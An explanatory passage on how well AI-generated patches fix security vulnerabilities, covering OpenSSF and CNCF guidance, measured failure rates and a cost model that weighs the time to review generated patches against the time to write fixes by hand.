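In October, OpenSSF (2026) announced its guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. In it, Wheeler advises developers not to assume that a model can correctly fix every vulnerability, and says a complete fix must meet three requirements. The table pairs each requirement with a failure that researchers have measured.

| What a fix must do | How generated patches have failed | Checks that can catch the failure |
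|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole vulnerability | 10.3% of Al-Maamari's patches passed the project's tests but did not stop the PoC | The original PoC, then variants of it |
| Add no new vulnerability | 4.5% of the patches in the 1Password study added one, by the automatic grades | Fuzzing and expert review |
| Leave the program's other behavior alone | 20.1% of the patches in the same study closed the vulnerability but changed something else | Developers' tests and a comparison of outputs on harmless inputs |

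A project's existing tests cover only part of the last requirement. Running the PoC is the easiest way to add some protection, and it would have caught all 33 of Al-Maamari's working but insecure patches.

Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write plenty of straightforward code but struggle with complex situations and project-specific knowledge. Wheeler expects them to do best when the fix is confined to one line or a few adjacent lines and someone has told them what needs fixing. Al-Maamari's results partly fit this. The model tended to score lower where the human patch was larger, and it had no successes with input validation, which depends on knowledge of the application. But three-quarters of its patches failed even though it was given the right code and the type of weakness.

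In *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts many open-source projects, gives similar advice to people who report flaws. It asks them to confirm that the proof of concept (PoC) works, test any suggested fix against it and review everything before filing. It warns that maintainers will give low priority to reports without a PoC. These rules move some of the checking from the maintainer to the reporter. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), OpenSSF is fairly hopeful that projects can cope with faster reports and fixes if they adopt the right practices.

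### Does reviewing a patch cost as much as writing one?

Mierczuk and colleagues argue that someone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to judge a patch often understands it well enough to write one. If so, a generated patch saves little work even when it is correct.

For the mruby bug on PatchBench, for example, the agent put its check in the wrong place. A reviewer had to understand how the compiler passes arguments to the virtual machine to notice this, and someone who knew that could probably have fixed the compiler without help.

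The cost also depends on how many bad patches a reviewer has to read. Let $R$ be the time to review one patch, $W$ the time to write a fix by hand, and $p$ the share of generated patches that are good. A reviewer who reads patches until a good one turns up spends $R/p$ on average, so generated patches save time only if

$$\frac{R}{p} < W, \quad \text{or} \quad R < pW$$

If only 26% of patches are clean, as in the 1Password study, the model saves time only when reviewing a patch takes less than about a quarter as long as writing the fix. If review took as long as writing, using the model would take nearly four times as long as doing the work by hand. That is a worst case, because a reviewer who understood the flaw well enough to reject the first patch would probably write the fix then instead of reading three more.

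Automatic checks reduce reviewers' work by removing bad patches before anyone reads them. Without checks, a reviewer of Al-Maamari's patches would read about four for each correct one. Reading only patches that compiled and passed the project's tests would lower that number to 1.4. Running the PoC as well would remove every patch the study counts as wrong, though stricter tests would probably find faults in some of the rest.

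The claim is also weaker for maintainers, who already know the code they are reviewing. CNCF points out in its advice that this knowledge also makes them better at directing a model, so the fix they release may look nothing like the one they received. But they still have to produce that fix, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that Google's own bug-finding service adds to their work for this reason.

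The claim is plausible for complex flaws and reviewers new to the code, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. The available times don't settle it. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 minutes per patch, and Iannone and colleagues' participants took an average of 68 minutes to compare patches for four vulnerabilities. Those participants couldn't run the code or look at the rest of the project, so a thorough review would probably take longer. Nobody timed how long the same people would have needed to write the fixes.

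Iannone and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide the missing comparison. Some participants would get generated patches that they could edit or discard, and others would write a fix from scratch. By including patches that look right but are wrong, the researchers could also learn whether people copy a model's mistakes into their own work.
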